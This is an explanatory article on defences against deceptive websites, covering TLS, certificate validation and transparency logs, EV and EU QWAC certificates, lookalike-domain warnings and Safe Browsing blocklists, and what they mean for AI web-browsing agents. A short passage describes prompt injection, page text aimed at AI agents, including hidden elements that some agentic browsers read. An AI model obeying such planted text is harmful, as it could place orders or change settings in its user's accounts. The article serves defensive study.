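# Technical defences against deceptive websites and their effect on the security of web-browsing agents

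## What a browser can verify about a website

A deceptive website misleads its visitors about who runs it, what it offers, what its terms are or what an action on it will do. The best-known form is phishing, in which the operator imitates a trusted party, such as a bank, to obtain passwords, payment details or other secrets. Other forms include fake shops, investment platforms that never pay out and "free" trials with hidden renewals, many of which do not imitate anyone. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the company Feedzai that online fraud cost its victims $442 billion in one year, with shopping scams the most common type.

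Browser makers, certificate authorities, search companies and security firms have built defences against deceptive websites. Some confirm which domain a visitor has reached. Others warn about addresses with a record of abuse, look for signs of fraud on the page, or make a login work only on the genuine site. Investigators also have tools for finding and removing a site after it has done harm. Most of this work was designed to protect human visitors. Web-browsing agents, which are AI systems that read web pages and click, type, log in or pay to complete a user's task, now encounter the same sites, and not all of the protection extends to them.

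All of these defences build on what a browser can establish while it loads a page.

### From address to displayed page

A browser tells websites apart by their origin, which consists of the scheme (http or https), the host name (such as example.com) and the port, a number that selects one service on the machine and defaults to 443 for https. In the examples in *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), two addresses on example.com that differ only in the path after the host name have the same origin, but changing http to https, port 80 to port 8080, or example.com to www.example.com produces a different one.

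An origin does not necessarily correspond to one person or company. In Barth's example, a university hosts every student's pages under one host name, so many authors share an origin. One company may also run several origins, and the browser treats them as separate even if it could confirm that they have the same owner.

To reach the host, the browser needs a numerical address. It asks a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory of host names, and takes the answer largely on trust. An attacker can send the browser to the wrong machine by tampering with the visitor's stored names or the DNS server, or by diverting internet traffic after the lookup. A scheme called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records so that resolvers can detect forged answers. Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, whose figures CircleID quotes, found that 36%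 of users' queries in 2025 went through a resolver that checks signatures, but only 7% of domains had signed their records. Browser makers have generally left DNSSEC checks out of the browser because, according to Can I use's *DNSSEC and DANE* page, the extra complexity outweighs the gain. Full adoption would not help much against fraud, because a signed record for a fraudster's domain only confirms the address of the fraudster's server.

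An encrypted connection makes up for most of the weakness in the DNS lookup. It uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery (Rescorla, 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). During the set-up, the server presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a host name to a cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that the certificate covers the host name in the address and that a chain of signatures links the certificate to an authority the browser already trusts. If a false DNS answer sends the browser to an impostor's machine, the impostor cannot complete the set-up because it lacks the private key.

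If a website's certificate fails the check, a browser must either ask its user for confirmation or break off the connection, according to *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for the web's request-and-reply protocol. An automated client must log the error and should break off the connection without asking. Even when a certificate passes, the browser still relies on the certificate authorities having issued their certificates with care.

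The browser then sends its request, along with its name and version, the visitor's preferred languages, and any cookies, which are small records that a site stores in the browser to recognise the visitor later. The server can vary its reply according to any of these. Under the IETF standard, a reply is "authoritative" if the origin's server determined it to be the most appropriate one for that request. This definition does not require the reply to be true or to be the same for every visitor.

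Finally, the browser draws the page and runs its scripts. The same-origin policy stops those scripts from reading or altering pages from other origins. A page can still display images from elsewhere, so a familiar logo is no evidence of who runs the site. If the visitor submits a form, the browser sends the contents to whatever address the page's author specified. The browser shows text, prices and pictures as the server delivered them.

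A browser's technical checks can therefore all pass while the visitor is mistaken about which site they are on. The IETF standard describes phishing as an attack on "the user's perception of authority". One old trick uses a part of the address format that once held a user name. Given bank.example@shop.example, the browser connects to shop.example, though a hurried reader sees the bank's name. The standard advises software to treat such links from untrusted sources as errors. No comparable rule covers a domain like www-wellsfargo.com, which is just a different host name from the bank's. *Deceit and Deception*, an older user study of phishing, found that such addresses could still receive high ratings for authenticity when they matched the content of the page.

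### Four kinds of deception

False identity, in which the operator poses as a brand, a public authority or some other party, is the kind of deception closest to what browsers check. The genuine party usually has its own domain, and anyone who knows that domain can compare it with the site's. Of the 363 reported scam sites that Wu and colleagues rebuilt to test AI agents, 240 impersonated a brand or authority. They chose sites to cover many types of fraud, so the figure is not an estimate of how common impersonation is on the web.

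A browser can make no such comparison for false claims or terms. A shop may be who it claims to be and still never ship the goods. Wu and colleagues counted 65 sites in their collection that offered goods or services the seller could not or would not provide, and 110 with fabricated customer reviews. One site advertised an online course for a single payment, but the terms behind its fine print enrolled every buyer in a membership at $29 a month. Even a perfect check of the operator's identity would not have prevented that charge.

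Operators can also show different content to different visitors, a practice usually called cloaking. They typically use it to show a harmless page to fraud scanners and the deceptive page to everyone else. Details sent with each request help them tell scanners from other visitors. Because a server's responses can legitimately vary, a browser that receives the deceptive version cannot tell from the connection that a harmless version exists.

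The newest kind, prompt injection, is aimed at AI readers. It is text in a page, or in other content an agent reads, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It need not deceive humans or even be visible to them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers, which are browsers or browser extensions with a built-in web-browsing agent. Two of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, read page elements that a human visitor could not see. TLS protects such text in the same way as the rest of the page.

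These kinds of deception often occur together. A cloaked site may also use a false brand, and a fake shop may combine false terms with text meant for agents.

### The fake ALDI shop

Wu and colleagues document a 2026 case that combines false identity with false claims. In a Google search for a television on wheels, the top sponsored listing offered one for A$124.25. The listing led to a page on a .shop domain that showed the same television at the same price. After about a second, that page redirected the browser to a store on another domain. The store used the ALDI name and offered the television for $86.53, next to counters that falsely suggested scarcity. Its contact page displayed the words "Trusted Store" and four "certifications" without an issuer.

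The real ALDI is a supermarket chain whose Australian site is aldi.com.au. It sells no such television, a fact included in Google's AI-generated search overview.

| Statement | Can the browser check it? |
|---|---|
| The page came from the host in the address bar | Yes, over https: the certificate must cover that host name |
| Nobody altered the page on its way | Yes, over https |
| The store and the page behind the ad have different origins | Yes: their host names differ |
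| The store's domain is not ALDI's | Only if something supplies aldi.com.au for comparison |
| ALDI runs the store | No |
| The seller has the television and will deliver it | No |
| The price is a reduction and stock is short | No |
| Four bodies have certified the store | No: the badges are part of the page |

The redirect proves little, since honest sites redirect visitors too. The mismatch with aldi.com.au is far better evidence, but using it requires knowing that the page presents itself as ALDI and that ALDI's Australian domain is aldi.com.au. Web protocols don't provide either fact. A person often knows both, but software has to recognise the brand on the page and look up its genuine domain in an outside list. If the fraudster had invented a shop name, the customer still would not have received the television, and there would have been no genuine domain to look up.

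Third-party endorsement badges cost a site's operator nothing and probably work. *Deceit and Deception* found that these badges, when paired with deceptive domains, raised human visitors' ratings of authenticity. That result is old and concerns people, so it does not establish how an AI agent weighs the same badges.

### When the visitor is an agent

A web-browsing agent works in a loop. It observes the current page, chooses an action and carries it out in the browser; the page changes, and the agent observes again. In the set-up that Wu and colleagues used, each observation consisted of a screenshot, the address and a list of the page's text and controls. The agent could click, enter text, select a control, scroll, open an address, or finish by sending the user a message. They write the loop as

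$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim Z(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state of the website at step $t$, including pages and dialogs that the agent has not reached, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_t$ is what the agent observes. $P$ gives the next state after an action, and $Z$ gives the part of that state that the agent sees. In one of their tasks, the user asks for the Windows version of a Discord beta. The agent clicks the download button, the site moves to a new state, and the next observation contains a dialog with a request for the user to turn off virus protection before installing.

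The operator of a deceptive website largely controls both what a click does ($P$) and what the agent sees of it ($Z$). The agent can check what it sees against the user's request, its training and whatever it looks up elsewhere. An agent shopping for a television would have seen the same ALDI pages as a person, with the same gaps in what the browser could verify.

Agents also often act inside the user's accounts. When a person logs in to a site, the site typically stores a cookie in the browser and treats later requests that carry the cookie as coming from that person. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that all seven agentic browsers could read pages personalised for the user in this way, though Atlas in its "Agent Mode" did so only if the user was logged in. Some of the products, such as Firefox's AI mode, seemed unable to act on a page. If an agent can act, a mistaken click may place an order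 or change an account setting under the user's name.

### Preventing, limiting and tracing

Preventive defences keep visitors from reaching a deceptive page, or get them to recognise it before they do anything harmful. In the ALDI case, the search company could have rejected the advertisement, the browser could have blocked the .shop address, or a shopping agent could have noticed the wrong domain and stopped. Each of these measures requires a person or program to judge the site correctly in the short time before payment, and mistaking an honest shop for a deceptive one turns its customers away.

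Some defences limit the damage a deceptive site can do without having to identify it as deceptive. A spending cap on a payment card limits the loss from a fake shop even if nobody has spotted the fraud. Similarly, the same-origin policy confines a malicious page's scripts without first deciding that the page is malicious. It does not protect a visitor who types a card number into the fake shop's own form, because the visitor is giving the data directly to the shop. Google has described "Agent Origin Sets", which restrict the agent in Chrome to origins related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how the system decides which origins are related, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

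Tracing, or after-the-fact attribution, begins once harm has occurred. Investigators try to find out who ran the site or authorised an action, so that someone can remove the site, punish the operator or compensate the victim. For the fake ALDI shop, the obvious leads are the two domain registrations, the advertiser's account with Google and the account that received any payments. Tracing comes too late to protect the first buyer, but it can help protect later ones, for instance when a victim's report puts the address on a blocklist.

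When an agent makes a purchase, investigators need to find out who runs the shop and also whether the user approved the purchase, the agent misjudged the page, or text planted in the page triggered the payment. They can't tell which from the login cookie, because the site receives the same one in all three cases.

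## Certificates, certificate logs and the identity shown to visitors

Before a certificate authority ties a host name to a key, it must check that the applicant controls that name. For most certificates this check, called domain validation, is the only one, so the authority does not verify the applicant's identity or honesty. An authority can complete domain validation in seconds without human staff.

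### Domain validation step by step

The largest issuer of domain-validated certificates is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, as Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues note in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (2025). It issues them through a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). If the operator of shop.example wants a certificate, a typical exchange runs as follows:

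1. Software on the operator's server creates a key pair for an account with the authority. It then sends an order for shop.example, signed with the account's private key.
2. The authority replies with a challenge containing a long random string, the token.
3. The software publishes a file at a fixed path on shop.example. The file contains the token joined to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the account's public key.
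4. The authority fetches the file from several points on the internet, so that an attacker who diverts traffic near one of them cannot fake the answer.
5. If the contents match, the software sends the public key that the website will use, and the authority signs a certificate for shop.example and that key.

The operator can instead put a value derived from the same token in the domain's DNS records. Either way, an outsider fails at step 3 because they cannot publish anything under shop.example. The fresh token prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and the account hash prevents another customer of the authority from claiming the result.

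Suppose a fraudster registers bank-login.example to imitate a bank at bank.example. The fraudster controls the new domain, so the software can publish the file there and the authority will find it. The exchange never involves the bank or its domain. The certificate the authority issues is accurate, because the holder of the key does control bank-login.example.

Authorities and browser makers set the rules for these checks in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, and have tightened them. A ballot published by the CA/Browser Forum (2025) phases out the remaining checks by email and telephone, and took effect on 12 January 2026 (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Results of Review Period*). Since March 2026, an authority can reuse a check for only 200 days, down from 398, as the certificate seller SSL.com explains in *How to Manage Domain Validation Under the 200-Day DCV Reuse Policy*. This shortens the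 period in which a former owner of a domain can still obtain certificates for it. The forum now also accepts a standing DNS record as proof of control, which makes automation easier, as CircleID describes in *A New DNS Validation Method for Simplified Certificate Automation*. All of these rules are aimed at people who try to get a certificate for a domain they do not control, so the owner of a deceptive domain such as bank-login.example can comply with them.

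### Should certificate authorities police content?

Some security companies think that authorities should refuse such applicants. When Let's Encrypt was preparing to open, people often asked its organisers how they would avoid issuing certificates to phishing sites, since a valid certificate could make a site look more legitimate. Aas (2015), the project's executive director, replied in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that he was not sure certificate issuance was the right level for policing phishing.

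A certificate authority is badly placed to judge a site's content. When it issues a certificate, it sees only a host name and a correct answer to a challenge. The operator may not have put up any pages yet, and can replace harmless ones an hour later. Renewals every few months give the authority more chances to look, but a phishing site can do its damage within a day. The authority can also only refuse or revoke a certificate for a whole host name, even if one page out of thousands is fraudulent. Since browsers mark unencrypted sites as insecure, refusal comes close to removing a site from the web, and a mistaken refusal would harm an honest business.

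A contributor to a Let's Encrypt forum thread, also titled *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, called the idea that a certificate authority vouches for a site a "layering confusion". The contributor argued that the web may never become fully encrypted if people expect the service that ties names to keys to vouch for sites as well.

The opposing argument is that some of the abuse was easy to foresee. Netcraft, an anti-phishing company, blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates in the first quarter of 2017, and argued that certificate authorities could catch much of this misuse automatically. That year, Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name. He estimated from a sample of 1,000 domains that 96.7% of these certificates, about 14,766, went to phishing sites, according to Slashdot's *Over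 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*. Lynch did not blame Let's Encrypt.

He estimated that refusing every name containing "PayPal" would have stopped nearly 15,000 phishing certificates and turned away about 500 other applicants. That is a good argument for sending a few famous names to a human reviewer, but a much weaker one for judging content in general. The rule would not stop a fake shop with an invented name, and fraudsters would have dropped the brand from the name or obtained a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under a domain. With a certificate for *.host.example, an operator can open paypal.host.example without telling the authority.

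Let's Encrypt used to check applicants' domains against Google's list of dangerous sites but later stopped, according to a reply in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* on the Let's Encrypt forum. Browsers can check such lists when someone visits a site, which is a better time to do it.

Part of the quarrel was about the padlock. In *Let's Encrypt are enabling the bad guys and why they should*, Helme blamed much of the problem on "overloaded" security indicators, because visitors took a sign of encryption for a sign of honesty. Google's remedy was to make the sign less prominent. In their slides for *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues showed Chrome going from a padlock with the word "Secure" to a padlock alone, and eventually to no mark. This addresses the concern that Aas's questioners had raised without requiring anyone to judge a website's content.

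### Certificate Transparency

Domain validation can also fail when a careless, hacked or coerced authority issues a certificate for bank.example to someone who does not control that domain. The bank would have no reason to notice, because the impostor shows the certificate only to victims. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates discoverable by recording them in public, append-only logs. Since 2018, Chrome and other major browsers have required every certificate to appear in these logs, as Dikshit and colleagues report.

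The authority prepares a near-final version of the certificate, called the precertificate, and submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, traditionally up to 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamps in the final certificate. When a visitor connects, the browser checks that the timestamps carry valid signatures from logs it recognises, and rejects the certificate if it has too few valid timestamps.

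A signed commitment would be worth little if the operator could later delete or alter entries unnoticed. The logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length, 32 bytes in this case, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. For a log with four entries $d_1$ to $d_4$, the tree is

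$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, d_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad r = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings. The leading 0 or 1 is a byte that prevents anyone from passing off an inner node of the tree as an entry. The operator signs the root $r$, which changes if any entry changes.

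To prove that $d_3$ is in the log, the operator supplies only $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, which form an inclusion proof. The checker computes $h_3$ from the certificate, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs one hash per level, so doubling the number of entries adds one hash. A log of a billion entries has 30 levels, because $2^{29}$ is about 537 million and $2^{30}$ about 1.07 billion, so the proof is at most $30 \times 32 = 960$ bytes. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

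Browsers do not normally request an inclusion proof during a visit, because asking a log about a certificate would reveal which site the person was opening. They rely on the timestamps, and independent auditors check that log operators keep their commitments. Google (2026) plans to combine the two steps in Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority signs the root of a tree that covers many certificates, and a website sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. The design is meant to reduce the amount of data sent, since signatures that can withstand quantum computers are typically 2 kB or more each and a conventional certificate chain contains several. Google intends to invite existing log operators to help start the system in the first quarter of 2027.

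### What a brand owner learns from the logs

Monitoring services download new log entries and search them for names their customers care about. An entry contains the host names the certificate covers, the authority that issued it, its validity dates and the site's public key. It contains nothing about the pages on the site, and for a domain-validated certificate it does not name the applicant.

If the bank finds a certificate for bank.example that it never requested, something has gone wrong at the authority or in the bank's own systems, and the bank can demand revocation. An authority breaks no rule by issuing a certificate for bank-login.example, but the certificate may point to a deceptive site, which the bank must investigate before it asks a hosting company or registrar to take the site down.

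Certificate logs can give early warning of a deceptive site. The authority submits the precertificate before it issues the final certificate, so the log entry may become public before the site can accept its first encrypted connection. Some fraudsters also obtain a certificate days before they put up the page. But delays at the log and the monitor can add up to several hours, enough time for a fraudster who moves fast to find victims.

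Many deceptive sites never produce a useful log entry. A wildcard certificate does not list the individual host names it covers. A phishing page on a large hosting platform may use a certificate that the platform obtained long before the page existed. Searching the logs for "ALDI" would find the fake television shop described earlier only if its operators had put the brand in a host name as well as on the page.

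### Extended validation and the studies that ended its display

Certificate authorities also sell certificates that require them to investigate the applicant. For an organisation-validated certificate, they do basic checks on the company. Extended validation (EV) adds a stricter check of the legal entity. For sites with EV certificates, browsers once prominently displayed the company's name and country beside the address, often in green. The hope was that a bank's customers would notice if the name was missing.

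Thompson and colleagues at Google tested that hope in a field experiment on Chrome users that was far larger than any earlier study of EV. Chrome showed the EV display to a control group and hid it from a treatment group. Most measures of people's behaviour on the sites did not change when the display was missing. The team also ran survey experiments with different designs for the EV display and the address, and none significantly improved people's understanding of who ran a login page.

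An EV display could help only if visitors remembered which sites normally had it and reacted to its absence. The experiment is good evidence that visitors did not do this. It does not settle what a better display might achieve. Dikshit and colleagues also describe the evidence on EV as old and limited.

Legal names can also mislead visitors because they are not unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. Safari then labelled his site with the company name a visitor would expect to see for the payments firm Stripe.

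By 2020 all major browsers had stopped prominently displaying the name of the certificate's owner, but visitors can still look it up. Desktop Firefox lists it in a panel behind the address-bar icon, and Mozilla added the missing name to Firefox for Android in version 148.

### The EU's qualified certificates

The European Union has since brought back the display of legal identity by law. Its eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, created qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) in 2014. Only providers accredited by a member state may issue them, and these providers are assessed at least every two years. Few websites adopted the certificates apart from payment services, which had a separate legal reason to use them.

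A 2024 revision requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the identity data "in a user-friendly manner", under the new Article 45 reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication*. Article 45a restricts their freedom to reject a certificate by allowing precautionary measures only after substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, according to Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024).

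Supporters argue that a supervised legal name makes a website's operator accountable and gives visitors something to compare with the brand on the page. Some supporters also object that a few foreign browser companies decide which authorities Europeans can rely on. Critics, including Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 500 scientists who signed an open letter, reply that visitors ignored EV names and would ignore these too. Their more serious concern is that if browsers had to accept an issuer controlled by a government, that government could obtain a certificate for someone else's website and read its visitors' traffic.

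Browser makers do use their power to drop a certificate authority. Most of them removed Entrust from their trusted lists in late 2024. Supporters thought the critics were exaggerating. ESD (2023), an association of qualified providers, responded to a joint industry statement by pointing out that Mozilla was the only browser maker to have signed it.

Much of this argument concerned drafts, and the technical standard that followed in 2025 weakened it considerably. *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* (Ristić, 2025) describes the two designs the standard allows. In the "1-QWAC" design, the qualified certificate also secures the connection, so its issuer must satisfy the browser's own requirements like any other certificate authority. In the "2-QWAC" design, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and a separate qualified certificate supplies the legal name. The website publishes a file, signed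 with the qualified certificate's private key, that lists the ordinary certificates it endorses.

Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, has published code that shows how a browser handles the two-certificate design. The browser first completes a normal encrypted connection. It then looks in the server's reply for a link to the signed file, fetches the file from the same origin without sending cookies, and checks it against the host name and the certificate already in use. If the download or the check fails, the page has no verified legal identity, but the connection still works.

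The separate certificate plays no part in encrypting the connection, so a rogue issuer cannot use it to intercept traffic. The issuer could still attach a false company name to a fraudulent site. Public logs would help expose this, but Dikshit and colleagues found that the QWAC specification does not address logging. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) proposed introducing logging once Europe has its own log infrastructure. Until then, a bank that monitors the existing logs could find the ordinary certificate of an impostor's site but miss the qualified one that carries the bank's name.

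The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) makes the 2025 standard the reference for QWACs in browsers from 6 January 2027. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. Mozilla has already turned on QWAC verification and display in desktop Firefox 153. The change does not affect Android, according to keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*.

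No field study has yet shown whether the new display protects anyone. Dikshit and colleagues found no official guidelines for how it should look. They also note that some types of QWAC require more thorough identity checks than others, and that the weakest checks are arguably less thorough than those for ordinary organisation validation. A fake shop can also operate without a QWAC, and visitors can infer very little from its absence because most honest shops don't have one either.

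### Warnings about lookalike and mixed-script names

Visitors to most sites don't see a legal name, so the domain name is their main evidence of the site's identity, and they read it badly. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that users were confident they could identify a site from its address but could be fooled by several ways of disguising it. Browsers therefore try to recognise some disguises themselves.

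One way to disguise a domain name is to use letters from another alphabet. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but is a different character, so "bаnk" with a Cyrillic letter is a different domain name. DNS stores such names in an ASCII encoding that begins with "xn--". Browsers show the original letters only if the name passes certain tests. If a name mixes Latin and Cyrillic, they generally show the encoded form in the address bar, so the name no longer looks like the brand it imitates.

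A test for mixed alphabets misses deceptive names written in a single alphabet. In 2017 the developer Xudong Zheng registered an all-Cyrillic domain that looked like apple.com in both Chrome and Firefox. Google then had Chrome apply a stricter rule to names made up entirely of Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. Such rules disadvantage people who write in Cyrillic, because their legitimate domain names may also appear as meaningless code.

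Chrome has a further check for lookalikes in any alphabet. It reduces a domain to a "skeleton" by replacing each character with a standard one of similar shape, so that a Cyrillic "а" becomes a Latin "a". It then compares the skeleton with those of popular domains and of sites the user visits often. Chrome also looks for names that differ from a popular one by a single character, and for host names that contain a popular domain, as in bank.example.login.example. If it finds a close match, it may show a full-page warning that suggests the better-known site, or a smaller notice if the evidence is weaker.

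This check does not protect customers of a small local bank that is missing from the list of popular sites, unless they already visit the bank's website often. Domains that add words to a company's name are also hard to judge, because many resellers, fan clubs and critics use such domains legitimately.

Some of these disguises should be easier for an AI agent to detect. A program that compares an address character by character with a stored one will not confuse a Cyrillic letter with a Latin one. But a model that reads the address from a screenshot may make the same mistake as a person, and an agent that never receives the address cannot make the comparison.

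### Legal identity for agents

The user studies of EV certificates found that people overlooked the company name, a problem software does not have. Before each payment, an agent could read the page's verified name, compare it with the merchant its user asked for, and look up the company in a public register. It could require a verified identity for purchases above a certain amount, or save the name with the order so that a cheated buyer knows which company to pursue. Dikshit and colleagues mention automation as a possible use of QWACs, and recommend that browsers provide identity data in a consistent, machine-readable form.

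The agent would still have to connect a legal name to a brand. If a user asked for YouTube, the agent would have to accept "Google LLC", and Carroll's certificate shows that even an exact match can mislead. A registration number and a country would identify the company more reliably, but the agent would need a trustworthy source for the right number and would still learn only which company it was paying.

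The more immediate obstacle is that most honest online shops lack a certificate that verifies their legal identity. An agent that required one would refuse these shops, so in the near future such a rule makes sense mainly for banks, public authorities and large payments.

No maker of a web-browsing agent appears to have announced that its product uses legal identity from certificates in this way. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested could not, because their observations of a page did not include its certificate. An agent built into a browser could do so more easily because the browser has already verified the certificate, but the agent's developers would have to pass the result to the model.

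## Blocklists of known deceptive addresses

A certificate shows that someone controls a domain, but not what they have done with it. Blocklists provide some of that information. A blocklist is a list of addresses that its operator considers dangerous, which a browser checks before or while loading a page. The most widely used is Google's Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use. It covers phishing and other deceptive pages, as well as sites that distribute harmful software. Page classifiers, which the next section covers, help Google find candidates for the list.

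Most of the engineering behind Google's blocklist goes into keeping it current on billions of devices and preventing Google from learning which sites people visit.

### How Safe Browsing checks an address

One page can have many spellings of its address, so the browser first converts the address to a standard form. Google's *URLs and Hashing* sets out the rules for version 5, the current version of the protocol. The browser puts the host name in lower case, removes anything after a # sign, decodes disguised characters and simplifies the path. Suppose a victim follows a link to http://LOGIN.bank-login.example/secure/./index.html?id=7#top. The standard form drops "#top" and the redundant "/./", and the browser then derives a set of shorter expressions from it:

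- login.bank-login.example/secure/index.html?id=7
- login.bank-login.example/secure/index.html
- login.bank-login.example/secure/
- login.bank-login.example/

It forms the same four again with bank-login.example as the host, which makes eight. Longer addresses produce more expressions, up to 30 (five hosts times six paths). If any expression is on the list, the address counts as dangerous. Google can therefore block a whole domain with one entry, or a single fraudulent page on a large hosting platform. Certificate authorities cannot be this precise. The expressions leave out the scheme and port, so two origins that differ only in those get the same result.

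The browser hashes each expression with a function called SHA-256 and keeps the first 4 of the resulting 32 bytes as a prefix. In the live version of the check, which Google's *Real Time Mode* specifies, the remaining steps are:

1. The browser looks for the full hashes in the "global cache", a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds one there, it skips the live query and consults only a list of threats stored on the device.
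2. Otherwise it looks for each prefix among recent answers from Google. An answer that has not expired settles the matter for that prefix.
3. It sends the remaining prefixes to Google.
4. Google returns the full hash of every listed expression that starts with one of those prefixes, along with the type of threat and an expiry time.
5. The browser compares the returned hashes with its own. If two match, Chrome shows a warning.

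The comparison in the last step is necessary because 4 bytes allow only $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, different prefixes. If the list contains one million distinct prefixes, a harmless expression matches one of them by accident with probability

$$p = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^{32}} \approx 0.00023,$$

or about 0.02%. A page with eight expressions has eight chances to match, so its probability is $1-(1-p)^8$, about 0.19%. A browser that warned on prefixes alone would show roughly two false warnings for every 1,000 such pages. An accidental match on all 32 bytes is so unlikely that it can be ignored.

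Blocking sites on hash prefixes alone would also allow sabotage. As Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* explains, an attacker could search for an address with the same hash prefix as an honest site, put malware there and wait for Google to list it. Browsers would then block the honest site too. Because browsers compare full hashes, the attack causes only an extra query. Google can also withdraw a mistaken entry at once by leaving its full hash out of the reply.

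If the live query fails, the browser falls back to the stored list of threats. Under Google's *Local List Mode*, the browser contacts Google only when a prefix matches an entry in that list, and if this second query also fails, the browser treats the page as safe. This avoids blocking pages whenever Google's server is unreachable, but it means a network fault can switch off the protection without the visitor noticing.

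### What Google and the relay learn

Many addresses share any given prefix, so a prefix alone does not reveal which page someone opened. But some of those addresses are far more popular than others. Educated Guesswork also points out that sending a prefix for a site together with one for a page on it narrows the possibilities considerably. If Google could link these queries to the visitor's network address, it could reconstruct part of that person's browsing history.

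Chrome therefore uses Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that places a relay, run by the content-delivery company Fastly, between the browser and Google's server. Chrome encrypts the prefixes with a public key from Google and sends them to Fastly, which removes the user's network address and forwards the request among those of many other users. Fastly can see who sent a query but can't read it, and Google reads the query without learning who sent it. Each request is encrypted separately. This hides more than an ordinary proxy that keeps one connection open for each user, which would let Google see that a series of queries came from the same person.

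The arrangement protects visitors only if the two companies do not combine their data. Google could also undermine it by giving one person a unique encryption key, which would make that person's requests identifiable. In *Safe Browsing Oblivious HTTP Gateway API*, Google promises to give everyone the same key, allows software makers to test this with different credentials, and recommends that they distribute the key to their users centrally.

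Microsoft's Edge uses a separate service, SmartScreen, for the same purpose. It checks the reputation of addresses and warns users about those Microsoft considers dangerous. Because the two companies compile their data separately, each catches some sites that the other misses.

### Why Google moved to live checks

Until 2024, Chrome by default compared addresses with a list stored on the device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. That was too slow, according to Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024), because most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes. The list had also become too large for some devices to store. A list on Google's server can be as long as necessary, and a new entry takes effect as soon as Google adds it.

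Suppose a phishing page stays up for ten minutes and Google lists it after three. If browsers refresh their lists every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, only 7 in 30 will receive the entry before the page disappears. A live check protects everyone who arrives after the third minute, unless their browser still holds an older answer for the address's hash prefix. Neither method protects people who arrive in the first three minutes.

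Live checks could solve only part of the problem, since Google's *Migration From V4* attributes about 25–30% of missed phishing protection to stale lists. The rest must have other causes, and an obvious one is that Google had not identified the page. Chrome's default mode protects only against sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe. The optional Enhanced protection mode also tries to judge unlisted pages, but it sends Google more data about the visit to do so.

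Not all browsers that use Safe Browsing check addresses live. Firefox began moving to version 5's local list mode in January 2026, according to Mozilla's *147.0 Firefox Release* (2026). Firefox can therefore still miss an entry that Chrome would receive at the same moment.

### How many deceptive sites the lists catch

In the largest recent measurement, *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) found only 52,696 of 286,237 reported phishing addresses (18.4%) on the Safe Browsing list. They collected the addresses over five months from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Their software revisited each page every 30 minutes until it failed to respond three times in a row. Over the same period, they downloaded the Safe Browsing list, which had about 10 million hashed entries, and checked it for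 the reported addresses.

The average delay before a listing was 4.53 days, which Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that browser protection leaves agents exposed. The median was only 5.8 hours, as a minority of very late listings pulled up the average. Either delay leaves the earliest visitors unprotected, but a typical delay of hours is much better than one of days.

Lee and colleagues also report that 83.93% of the sites were already offline when Safe Browsing detected them, but this figure is hard to interpret. One passage in the paper compares takedowns with the average delay of 108.73 hours. If the percentage was calculated that way, it mainly shows that few phishing sites last four and a half days. The median site on the list stayed up for 7.86 hours, two hours longer than the median delay, whereas one would expect the typical delay to exceed the typical lifespan if most listings had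 come after takedown.

Redirection made listing less likely. Of the reported addresses, 11.44% were listed and led directly to a phishing page, while 6.97% were listed and redirected the visitor elsewhere. The researchers identified 1,994 groups of addresses connected by heavy redirection. Safe Browsing had entries for only 189 of these groups, and the entries included the page where victims ended up in only 29. Blocking only the first link in a chain achieves little, because an operator can easily replace that link and keep the final page.

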